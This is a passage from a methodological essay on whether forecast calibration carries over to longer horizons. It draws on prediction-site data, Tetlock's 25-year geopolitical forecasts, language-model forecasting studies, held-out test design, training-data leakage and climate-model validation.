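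Estimates from real data are equally scattered. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav fitted two curves to about 48,000 Metaculus forecasts to find the horizon at which forecasts become almost worthless. Both curves level off at 0.25, the Brier score of a constant 50% forecast, and niplav counted forecasts as almost worthless at 0.24. The logistic curve reached that score at 3.6 years and the exponential curve at about 75 days. For PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record and judge their own predictions, the corresponding horizons were 18 years and less than a day. The logistic curves fitted slightly better, and niplav prefers them because forecasters are clearly better than chance at 100 days, but warns against trusting any of these numbers much.

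### Why longer horizons can get better scores

An analyst who skips step 1 and sorts all forecasts by horizon may find that accuracy is higher at longer horizons. This happens with 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Mean Brier score | Expected score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
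| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

This trend is not a reason to expect forty-year forecasts to be better still, because the long-range questions were presumably of a different and easier kind. The last column gives the score that the same forecasts would get if they were perfectly calibrated, which is lower when the forecasts are closer to 0% or 100%. That score falls by 0.020, nearly as much as the actual score, so people gave more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions, mostly low ones. More experienced forecasters do not explain the improvement, since the mix of experience was similar at every horizon.

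niplav separates three comparisons that are easy to confuse. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was close to zero on both sites (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Across questions, those that stayed open longer got slightly better scores on PredictionBook, while Metaculus showed no clear relationship. But within a single question, forecasts made earlier were generally worse on both sites. A trend that holds within groups but disappears or reverses when someone pools them is called Simpson's paradox.

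The comparison within questions is the right one for step 1, but it is also hard to extrapolate. When niplav fitted a straight line to each Metaculus question and averaged the lines, the Brier score rose by 0.003 per day. At that rate it would pass 1, the worst possible score, in less than a year. Most of these questions were open for only months, so the slope mainly reflects how quickly news arrives shortly before a question resolves. It is little help in estimating how much accuracy differs between ten-year and forty-year forecasts.

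### Expecting events that do not happen

Calibration on PredictionBook got worse at longer horizons even as the Brier scores improved. Events given a 70% chance happened an estimated 64% of the time when the horizon was under a year, about 53% at one to three years, and about 49% beyond five years. These estimates come from straight lines fitted to half of the forecasts by people who had made at least 25. They are only rough, since the line for the longest horizons gives a negative probability for a 10% forecast.

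Community forecasts on 798 Metaculus questions followed a similar pattern. Forecasts made within a year of resolution were well calibrated, but events happened less often than earlier forecasts implied. This may be because most questions are about whether something will happen, and people are reluctant to give a very low probability to a plausible event that has years to occur.

Part of the pattern could also come from how these analyses measure the horizon. niplav counted the days until someone judged a PredictionBook question, not until its due date, and the figures above also use the time to resolution. In the earlier example of a perfect predictor and 1,000 events with a 30% chance of happening within ten years, about 163 happen in the first five years and 137 in the next five. If the analyst sorts by time to resolution, the "over five years" group contains those 137 events and the 700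 that never happened, so only 16% of the events in the group happened. The predictor's forecasts appear 14 points too high at long horizons, although they were exactly right. Their Brier score in that group is 0.155 instead of the correct 0.21, so sorting this way also makes long-range forecasts look more accurate. Measuring every horizon to the original due date avoids both errors.

### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

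The best evidence on longer horizons comes from forecasts that political scientists collected by asking clear questions in advance, unlike most of the old forecasts that Muehlhauser found impossible to score. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that had all come due by 2022. Forecasters estimated the probability that each country on a list would officially declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

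The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The first group included four specialists in nuclear weapons, and the second included eleven, as well as nine specialists in border conflicts. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** frequency of yes | 2% | 10% | 12% |
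| Brier score of always forecasting that frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brier score of specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Brier score of other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Borders:** frequency of yes | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Brier score of always forecasting that frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Brier score of specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

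Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders were less accurate at longer horizons, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Specialists had a clear advantage over other forecasters on nuclear weapons but none on borders. Specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that had become declared nuclear powers after 25 years, while the other forecasters had given them 52%.

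The low base rates make the decline hard to interpret. At five years, only one of the 42 nuclear questions resolved yes, so someone who always said "no change" would also have scored 0.02. Converted to skill, the specialists' nuclear scores are roughly zero at five years (rounding makes this figure especially uncertain), 0.67 at ten and 0.50 at 25. For borders, skill is about 0.33, 0.36 and 0.12. A curve fitted to the raw nuclear scores would therefore reflect both how many countries had changed status by each date and how well anyone had foreseen it.

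Rare events also have little influence on an average score. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. Someone who always gives the base rate scores about 0.149. Someone who gives the base rate on the first half but predicts the second half perfectly scores 0.125. The improvement is small, even though forecasts of rare events might be the most useful.

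The direction of the errors also differed between topics. At 25 years, the average forecast was 6 points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 points too low for borders. An analyst who learned from PredictionBook to lower every long-range forecast would have made the border forecasts worse.

Tetlock and colleagues extended their results to 50 and 100 years with a log-logistic curve, in which the Brier score at horizon t is

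1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

and α and β are positive numbers chosen to fit the data. On this curve, nuclear forecasts would still beat a constant 50% after a century, while border forecasts would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. The curve eventually approaches a score of 1, meaning confident forecasts that are always wrong, whereas niplav's curves stop at 0.25. Both choices are assumptions about horizons that the data do not reach.

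The questions were also unusually suitable for long-range forecasting. The researchers deliberately chose variables that change slowly, and they describe the period as placid. Their results show that some 25-year forecasts can be informative, but accuracy may decline much faster for questions about new technologies or markets.

### Does short-run accuracy identify the best long-run forecasters?

An analyst could rely on the people who forecast best over short horizons instead of extending a curve. The Forecasting Research Institute tested part of this idea. In 2022 it recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about catastrophes by 2100. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential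 Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's follow-up report, scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

People with high estimates of long-run risk were about as accurate on short-run questions as people with low ones. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate, so their short-run scores give no reason to prefer either group's view of the long run.

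Short-run skill may still matter, because with only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score and weakens any correlation. Many of the questions could also be answered well without much skill. They concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The next large set of questions comes due in 2030 and will allow a comparison with accuracy over five to eight years. Even a strong correlation would show only which estimates the better forecasters favoured, and they could share a mistake about 2100.

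### Language models and time-series models

Recent tests of AI forecasters cover much shorter horizons, usually hours to months. Across these tests, accuracy tends to fall as the horizon lengthens, but it can improve or worsen relative to a baseline.

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tested two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on continuing a series of numbers. Given only the past values, both models were more accurate at short horizons, but not at longer ones, than a simple rule that repeats the last seasonal pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 7% larger than the rule's at medium horizons and 5% larger at long ones. Giving it structured information about events affecting the series cut its overall error by 41%, with the largest benefit at short horizons. A skill curve fitted only to the short horizons would have missed the point at which these two models fell behind the rule, though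 newer models may do better.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, reports that in *Prophet Arena*, a test on live prediction markets, some language models had better Brier scores than the market well before resolution, but the market was more accurate near the end because it reacted faster to news. The models were generally less accurate further from resolution, but their skill relative to the market was higher. Comparisons across horizons therefore need a single, stated baseline.

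Changing the horizon can also change the question. In *LEAF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro classified trends in weather and electricity data more accurately over seven days than over three. As with PredictionBook, the questions differ between horizons, and a seven-day trend may be less noisy than a three-day one.

### Why calibration can hold while skill falls

None of these skill curves determines whether the probabilities are calibrated. A forecaster who knows less about the distant future can stay calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities. For a calibrated forecaster on questions with base rate b, the Brier score equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of the forecasts. If the naive forecast is always b, then

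skill = (variance of the forecasts) / (b(1 − b)).

Suppose half of the questions in the invented example resolve yes, and the predictor always gives one of two probabilities equally far from 50%. A skill of 0.25 at five years corresponds to calibrated forecasts of 25% and 75%. At 25 years, calibrated forecasts would be 30% and 70% under the power law, but 42% and 58% under the exponential. If the exponential is right and the predictor still forecasts 25% and 75%, the events it gives 75% will happen only about 58% of the time, and its skill will be negative. It could avoid negative skill by moving its forecasts towards 50%, without learning anything new about the events.

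In Tetlock and colleagues' results, forecasts on two topics differed in accuracy but were about equally well calibrated. Averaged over all three horizons, the specialists' Brier score was 0.034 for nuclear weapons and 0.097 for borders, but the calibration term was 0.002 for both. The border forecasts scored worse because the specialists were less able to tell which borders would change.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in five time-series foundation models, which train on many kinds of numerical data and then forecast new series. They measured calibration as the average gap between each stated percentile and the share of outcomes that fell below it. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the models forecast further ahead, but on several datasets the calibration gap stayed near or below five percentage points even at 64 steps. But on patent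 data, every model was overconfident.

How a model produces a long forecast also affects its calibration. Some models can predict only a limited number of steps at once, so to forecast further they feed their own predictions back in as if they were observations. Adler and colleagues found that all the models they tested in this way were overconfident over long ranges. Two models that produced the whole forecast in one pass were not significantly overconfident or underconfident. Analysts should likewise check whether a predictor that reasons through a chain of intermediate events carries the uncertainty about each event into the next.

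### Changes of regime

Every curve assumes that whatever reduced accuracy over the measured horizons will keep reducing it in the same way at longer ones. A war, a new technology or a change in the law can break the relationships the forecasts depend on, and no choice of curve can correct for this if the record contains no such change.

Suppose the power law holds as long as conditions stay the same, so that a predictor can give calibrated forecasts of 30% and 70% at 25 years, but that each year there is a 3% chance of a change that makes all its earlier forecasts uninformative. The chance of seeing no such change in a five-year record is 86%, so the analyst will probably have no sign of the danger. Over 25 years, the chance of avoiding one is only 47%. If one happens, only 50% of the events that the predictor put at 70% will come true. Thousands more resolved questions from the same five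 years would not help, because they share the same history.

In the nuclear forecasts, a single event would have changed which group scored better. In 1997, specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for the other forecasters. No such attack happened, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had happened, the specialists' Brier score on nuclear war would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Because there is only one outcome to observe, nobody can tell from it whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

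AI progressed faster than forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected. Superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts, while the actual cost was $7.50. Correcting the hydrogen forecasts for the excessive caution seen on the AI questions would have made them worse, even though the same people made both sets of forecasts over nearly the same horizon.

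## Testing the procedure on held-out questions that imitate the shift

Every method so far assumes something about the target questions that nobody can check on those questions. An analyst can still test the whole procedure on a similar problem with known answers by hiding the answers to some resolved questions, running the procedure on the rest, and comparing the results with the hidden answers.

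### Running a rehearsal

1. Clean the record first, including the bias from early resolvers.
2. Choose which questions to hide. They should differ from the visible ones in the same features, and by about as much, as the target questions differ from the whole record.
3. Before looking at any hidden answer, write down the split, every step of the procedure and the criterion for success. The criterion might be that corrected forecasts come within five points of the observed frequency and that the procedure abstains on at most a fifth of the hidden questions.
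4. Run the procedure with the visible answers, plus the features and forecasts of the hidden questions.
5. Reveal the hidden answers and score the result once. Anyone who then changes the procedure needs new hidden questions to test it on.

The hidden and visible parts should differ as much as the original target and the record do, which the membership classifier measures. In the 300-question example, it separated the record from the target with a c-statistic of 0.78. The analyst could get the same c-statistic between the two parts by hiding 45 long-horizon and 5 short-horizon questions, keeping 55 long and 110 short ones visible, and setting the other 85 short ones aside. About 53% of the hidden questions came true, so uncorrected forecasts of 70% are 17 points too high, while reweighting the visible part gives the right figure. With only 50 hidden questions, the margin of error is about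 14 points, so the rehearsal can barely detect the 17-point error. A split by topic could also produce a c-statistic of 0.78, but it would not test the change in horizon.

Step 3 limits abstention because a procedure can avoid errors by never answering. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for deciding which of a language model's answers are safe to use. The method accepted no answers to hard questions when it was calibrated on easy ones, and calibrating it on hard questions made its threshold so strict that it accepted no answers to easy ones either.

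If the procedure has random steps, such as training a classifier, the analyst should repeat it and look at the bad runs as well as the average. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. One set-up easily passed a test based on its average score, but the worst 5% of its training runs scored less than a tenth of what guessing would.

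### Why random splits test the wrong thing

A random split gives the hidden and visible parts the same mix of questions, so the test doesn't imitate the shift. If the analyst hid a random half of the 300, about 70% of the hidden questions would resolve yes and the uncorrected forecasts would pass the test.

Ecologists have the same problem when they draw maps from scattered surveys. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, predicted the number of plant species across South America from clusters of survey plots. With random splits, most held-out plots had a training plot close by, and the model explained 71% of the variation. When they chose splits in which the distances from held-out to training plots matched the distances from the rest of the continent to the nearest plot, the model explained 47%. A simpler model with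 5 of the 11 predictors explained 52% on the matched splits, although both models explained 71% on random splits.

In the mine experiments, random splits gave scores 0.14 higher than tests on a new phone and 0.41 higher than tests on a new person. Platte and colleagues therefore treat the random-split score only as an upper bound.

Matching the shift helps, but it may not be enough. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of split on seven language tasks, then tested the models on new text from similar sources. Random splits overestimated performance on the new text in all seven tasks. Training on short sentences and testing on long ones overestimated it in five, and splits designed to make the two parts as different as possible did so in four. When detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made 81% fewer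 errors than guessing on random splits, 71% fewer on the deliberately different splits and 45% fewer on new text. Models can do worse on new text even when it is not obviously different from the original data. In labelling parts of speech, they also did worse on new text than on any of the splits, yet a simple classifier could tell the new text from a section of the original data with only 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for two sections of the original data.

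### Choosing what to hide

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Five splits seem useful for target questions that resemble nothing in the record.

| Questions to hide | What this imitates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the longest horizons | A target due later than anything in the record | Changes that take longer to appear than the record has lasted |
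| A whole topic | A subject with no resolved questions | Subjects on which nobody can write a checkable question |
| Those with the least data | Thin evidence | Questions on which there are no data at all |
| Those that experts rate hardest | A target with few close precedents | Difficulty that the experts do not recognise |
| Those that took longest to check | Questions that nobody has paid to check | Questions that no payment could settle |

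Target questions usually differ in several of these ways at once, so the analyst should also try hiding questions that combine them, such as those with both a long horizon and little data. This leaves a smaller sample, and few records have many long-horizon questions to begin with.

The split by difficulty matters because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation, given in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. If a predictor shows the same pattern, a correction fitted to easy questions will make its forecasts more extreme, when its forecasts on hard questions should become less extreme.

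Deciding which questions are hard is not simple. The analyst can't use the predictor's errors, because hiding the questions it got wrong guarantees a failure. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models to six benchmarks. They assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

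1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The resulting ratings had little to do with human measures such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. Expert ratings may work better for forecasting, since models in the study of scientific experiments described earlier did better on the tasks that experts considered predictable.

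Kordi and colleagues then trained models on one of ten difficulty levels and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and the benefit shrank as the gap widened. In some cases the models did worse than with no training. Earlier studies had been more optimistic, but they mostly relied on human ratings and two or three broad levels of difficulty. More recently, nearly every training method in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) improved results on hard planning tasks, even when the training tasks were all easy. Those hard tasks needed more steps of the same kind, which might explain the better result. A question about a chemical's effects over forty years might instead involve a kind of harm that never appears within a year. All these experiments measured accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration.

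### Experiments on calibration

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of whether calibration holds under a shift. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, kept calibration good under slight distortion but not severe distortion.

| Calibration error (ECE) across distorted versions of a small-image dataset | Median | Exceeded in a quarter of versions |
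|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 3.7% | 11.0% |

On ad-click data, temperature scaling did slightly worse than no correction, with a median error of 11.3% against 9.7%. Someone who tested only with mild distortions would have accepted a correction that was inadequate under severe ones.

Later work studies language models. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. On two question sets unlike its training data, this gave lower calibration error than the best method that elicits a single confidence. The researchers treat a third set separately, as a more extreme shift, and say that calibration outside the training distribution remains difficult.

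The experiment closest to forecasting is by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They built OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions generated from news articles up to April 2025, and used it to train a small language model with rewards for accuracy and calibration. They then tested the model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not used in training. Calibration improved on these questions and on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, one of factual recall and two of academic knowledge and reasoning.

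So calibration learned on one kind of question can carry over to different kinds. But here it carried over from uncertain events to questions somebody could already answer, and the regulator needs it to work on questions nobody can answer yet. The form of the questions also mattered. Training only on yes/no questions barely improved the score on open-ended ones, from −0.009 to 0.004 (higher is better), while training on open-ended questions raised it to 0.086.

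For questions due as late as 2028, Chandak and colleagues could test only whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. They report in the main text that two measures of inconsistency fell by 44% and 19%, but a table in their appendix gives 15% and 4%. The same table shows that the model's probabilities for statements and their negations became less consistent.

### Why test sets give overoptimistic results

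Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, study methods for getting true answers out of a language model when people cannot supply the answers. Some of these methods train on easy questions in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones, and others use no answers. The researchers argue that the usual test sets are too clean in three ways, and they built new ones to show how this affects the results.

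Truth may not be the most prominent feature in real data. When researchers added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by over ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five.

True and false cases are not always equally common. Real threats, for example, are rare. On a task of spotting malicious computer commands, the methods trained on data with 99% or 100% safe examples did poorly, with a c-statistic of at most 0.75. A method trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

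*Every question has an answer.* Researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, for which a method should give middling confidence scores. Several methods ranked correct mathematics answers above incorrect ones well, with c-statistics above 0.8, but all of them gave the value judgements about the same confidence scores as the mathematics answers.

Canavan and colleagues tested only a sample of methods, on models that are no longer recent, and they concede that the mixture of mathematics and politics is unrealistic. An analyst could still easily reproduce the three faults in a forecasting rehearsal by hiding questions on which public opinion turned out to be wrong, making harmful outcomes as rare as they are in the target, and adding some questions with no true answer to see whether the predictor still gives extreme probabilities. Canavan and colleagues warn that without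 answers from the real task, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

### When the predictor has already seen the answers

A language model that read about the events during training may know the answers even if they are withheld from the calibration procedure. The usual check compares the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' training data ended, so none could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the questions that resolved earlier, which the check would count as leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their training ends than about later months, and Zhang and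 Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this advantage from leaked answers.

Their model of leakage shows why even a faint memory matters. Suppose it moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the squared error falls by a fraction

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

With w = 0.5, leakage cuts the model's squared error by 75%. If its forecast without leakage was 70% and the event did not happen, leakage lowers the forecast to 35% and the squared error from 0.49 to 0.12.

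The same formula implies that leakage shrinks the average gap between forecast and outcome by the fraction w in any group of questions defined by their features. If w is 0.5, a nine-point gap would look like 4.5 points, so a procedure that should fail a five-point criterion would pass. Leakage can also make good forecasts look too cautious. If a calibrated predictor gives 50% to every question in a group and w is 0.3, its forecasts become 65% for the events that happened and 35% for the others. Every event given 65% happened, so a correction fitted to these forecasts would push later forecasts of 65% towards certainty.

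Zhang and Stadie measure leakage by looking for a sudden change in the score at the date when the training data end, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Alternatively, they compare the model with another that cannot have seen the answers but whose knowledge fades at a similar rate. They tested these methods on planted leaks by training two copies of one model on the same text, except that some of the documents for one copy stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. That copy's advantage in Brier score was about zero for questions with no such documents, about 0.01 for questions with one, and 0.063 for questions with 64.

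Among the released models tested, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at the end of its training data, measured against forecasts that related models had made in real time. Five other models had suspicious raw differences but no significant leakage after adjustment. The tests could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

The safest test uses forecasts recorded before the events. A new language model has no such forecasts, so its tests are limited to the short period since its training data ended. Search tools can also leak answers, so Chandak and colleagues gave their model only articles from fixed monthly archives, published at least a month before each question resolved.

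### Three rehearsals and a more distant target

Suppose the visible questions have horizons of up to a month and a half, and the analyst hides questions with horizons of three, six and twelve months. These are one, two and three doublings of the longest visible horizon. After correction, the forecasts are 2, 4 and 9 points too high. The criterion allowed an error of up to five points, so the procedure passes at three and six months and fails at twelve.

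The full record reaches one year. The analyst now wants to apply the procedure to sixteen-year questions, which are four doublings beyond the record, and to the forty-year chemical question, which is 5.3 doublings beyond it.

| Curve fitted to the three gaps | Sixteen years | Forty years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12 points | 17 points |
| Quadratic | 17 points | 32 points |
| Exponential | 19 points | 51 points |

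Even the rise from 2 to 9 might be chance. With 200 hidden questions in each split and frequencies near 70%, each gap has a margin of error of about six points. Reducing that to two points would take about 2,000 questions per split.

Meyer and colleagues do not apply a test result to any place that differs more from the training data than the hidden plots did. By that strict rule, the three rehearsals provide no evidence about either target. With large enough samples, they would support a claim of five-point accuracy up to four years, which is four times the longest horizon in the record. Even that claim assumes that going from one year to four is like going from six weeks to six months.

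To go further, the analyst has to assume a limit on how fast the gap can grow. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (2024) proves a bound under this kind of assumption. If the average loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, an estimate from the nearest checked points is wrong by at most L times the distance to them, plus sampling error. If the calibration gap grows by at most five points per doubling, it is at most 14 points at sixteen years and 21 at forty. But the gap grew by two points over one doubling and five over the next, so it may grow by more than five over the one after that.

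### How much repeated success is worth

A rehearsal can only use hidden questions that have resolved, because the analyst has to score them. Hiding the questions that were most expensive to check, for example, still leaves out those that nobody ever paid to check. Passing the rehearsals is therefore evidence that calibration will carry over to the target questions only if the shift from resolved to target questions resembles the shifts in the rehearsals.

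A defender of the procedure could reply that repeated success across varied splits is still evidence. If the procedure works when the analyst holds out long-horizon questions, then whole topics, then questions with little data, it would be surprising if it failed on the next shift.

The strength of this reply depends on the alternative hypothesis. Suppose a robust procedure passes any given split 90% of the time and a fragile one 30% of the time. Each pass triples the odds that the procedure is robust, so five independent passes multiply them by 243. In practice the factor would be smaller, because the splits share a predictor, a few years of history and often the same question writers. But however many splits a procedure passes, we cannot distinguish one that works everywhere from one that fails only on questions that cannot resolve, just as we could not use any record to distinguish the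 two worlds in the discussion of overlap.

Passing varied rehearsals is good evidence that a procedure isn't generally fragile, and it makes transfer more plausible when the target questions differ from the record only in ways the splits have tested. The evidence is much weaker when the reason a question has no answer also affects how well the predictor does on it, as with harms that build up too slowly for anyone to have recorded them. Failures are easier to interpret. If a procedure is already nine points off at eight times the longest visible horizon, there is little reason to trust it at forty times.

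## How climate science argues from checked forecasts to century-scale projections

Climate scientists have dealt with an extreme version of this problem for decades. Weather services check their forecasts every day, but governments want to know how warm the world will be in 2100, roughly 2,000 times as far ahead as a two-week forecast.

### Why verified weather forecasts do not score a claim about 2100

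A weather forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere. Small errors in those measurements grow, and after about two weeks the forecast is little better than the average for the time of year. A climate projection estimates long-run averages, such as the typical summer temperature over twenty years, for an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions, rather than the weather on a particular date. According to RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, the main source of error at short range is the exact course of the weather. That error averages out over time, while errors in the model and in the assumed emissions keep growing and become the main source.

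A record of weather forecasts is therefore weak evidence about long-run warming. Suppose one model warms by 0.2°C per decade and another by 0.3°C. After ten days they differ by about 0.0003°C, and the difference never builds up because the next forecast starts again from fresh measurements. Thousands of verified forecasts could leave the two models tied, even though their projections for 2100 would differ by about 0.75°C.

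Projections are also conditional. Modellers publish one for each of several emissions paths, and at most one of those paths will happen.

### Calibrating projections with seasonal forecasts

Weather and climate models share much of their physics, including how clouds and rain form. Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Toward seamless prediction*, use this to correct climate projections. They discount a model's probabilities for the end of the century if the same kind of model gives unreliable (the meteorologists' word for miscalibrated) probabilities for the coming season, which can be checked. Weisheimer, Palmer and colleagues (2007) give a practical motive in an earlier abstract, *Reliability of Climate-Change Projections of Precipitation*. After two dry winters in southern England, the government had to consider whether the country needed a national water grid.

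The correction uses a calibration curve. A winter counts as dry if it would have ranked among the driest third in a past reference period, so the base rate is one in three. If, for example, 42% of winters turn out dry when seasonal forecasts give a 60% chance, then a projection that 60% of winters will be dry late in the century becomes 42%. If the seasonal forecasts carry no information, every projection becomes 33%. In a 2008 talk, *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate*, Palmer showed that seasonal forecasts of dry winters in northern Europe were poor, and concluded that the strong probabilities in the climate projections should be discounted.

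Unlike comparing the models with one another, this can catch errors that all the models share. But going back to 33% means assuming that the past frequency is the right default, which is questionable when the climate is changing. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* shows how much the reference period can matter. The forecast chance of a cold British winter in 2009–10 was 20% when calibrated against the previous 40 years, but would have been over 40% against the previous ten.

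A good seasonal record also doesn't test slow processes, such as the melting of ice sheets. Palmer and colleagues treat seasonal reliability as necessary for trust in projections, but not sufficient. Even calling it necessary may be too strong, since a seasonal forecast can fail because of inaccurate starting conditions, which hardly matter by 2100.

Sometimes an even shorter forecast can test a long-range claim. The physicist David Stainforth and colleagues ran many altered versions of one climate model and found some that warmed far more than usual without any obvious fault in their long-run averages. The highest warming came from versions in which rising clouds mixed in little of the surrounding air. Palmer reported that when researchers cut this mixing to a fifth in a weather model, the processes that heat and cool the air were out of balance from the start of the forecast. This suggests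 that so little mixing is unrealistic. Such a short forecast can test the process behind the high warming because the mixing acts within hours, even though the warming takes decades. The test is not conclusive, however, because it used a different model.

### Simulating recent and ancient climates

Modellers also check whether a model reproduces the warming since the nineteenth century. This test is weaker than it seems, because modellers already know the answer and may have adjusted the model with it in mind. Errors can also cancel. A model that responds too strongly to carbon dioxide can still match the past if it exaggerates the cooling from air pollution, but it will predict too much warming as the pollution clears.

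Ancient climates let researchers test models against larger changes. At the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the world was around 5 to 7°C colder than in the nineteenth century, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues simulated that period with CESM2, a climate model with an unusually strong response to carbon dioxide, and got a cooling of more than 11°C. They concluded that CESM2 probably also overestimated future warming.

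The ice age climate differed from today's by about as much as some projections for 2100 do, so testing models on it comes closer to testing those projections than any test on recent weather. However, the ice age was colder than today, and clouds may respond differently to cooling than to warming. Scientists also have to infer ice age temperatures from evidence such as the chemistry of fossil shells.

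### How older projections turned out

Some projections are now old enough to check directly. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much and three projected too little.

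A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because emissions took a different path. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming (ΔT) by the change in human influence on the planet's energy balance (ΔF, in watts per square metre), and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF.

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a change of 1.8 watts, and the world warmed by 0.6°C after a change of 1.2. The projection would be 50% too high, but the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model's physics would pass the test. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

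In the best-known case, James Hansen's 1988 projection, the scenario his team considered most plausible overestimated the warming by about 54%. That scenario assumed that human influence on the climate would grow 27% faster than it did. After correcting for this, the overestimate is about 21%, which is within the margin of error.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a climate model can be right decades ahead. Many of the projections date from a time when people thought the world had been cooling. But several of the 1970s models succeeded partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their temperature response too strong, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the assumed forcing too weak.

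The 17 projections also provide fewer than 17 independent tests, because five are alternative scenarios from two models and all are checked against the same few decades of Earth's history. The comparison covers only global average temperature, not regional rainfall, for example. It tests accuracy rather than calibration, because it compares warming trends and not probabilities.

### Letting one model play the real world

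Researchers can test a method for correcting climate projections against a simulated future, since the real climate of 2100 can't be observed yet. In a perfect-model test, they treat one model's output as the truth. Using its simulated past as the observations, they apply the method to the other models' projections and score the corrected projections against the chosen model's future.

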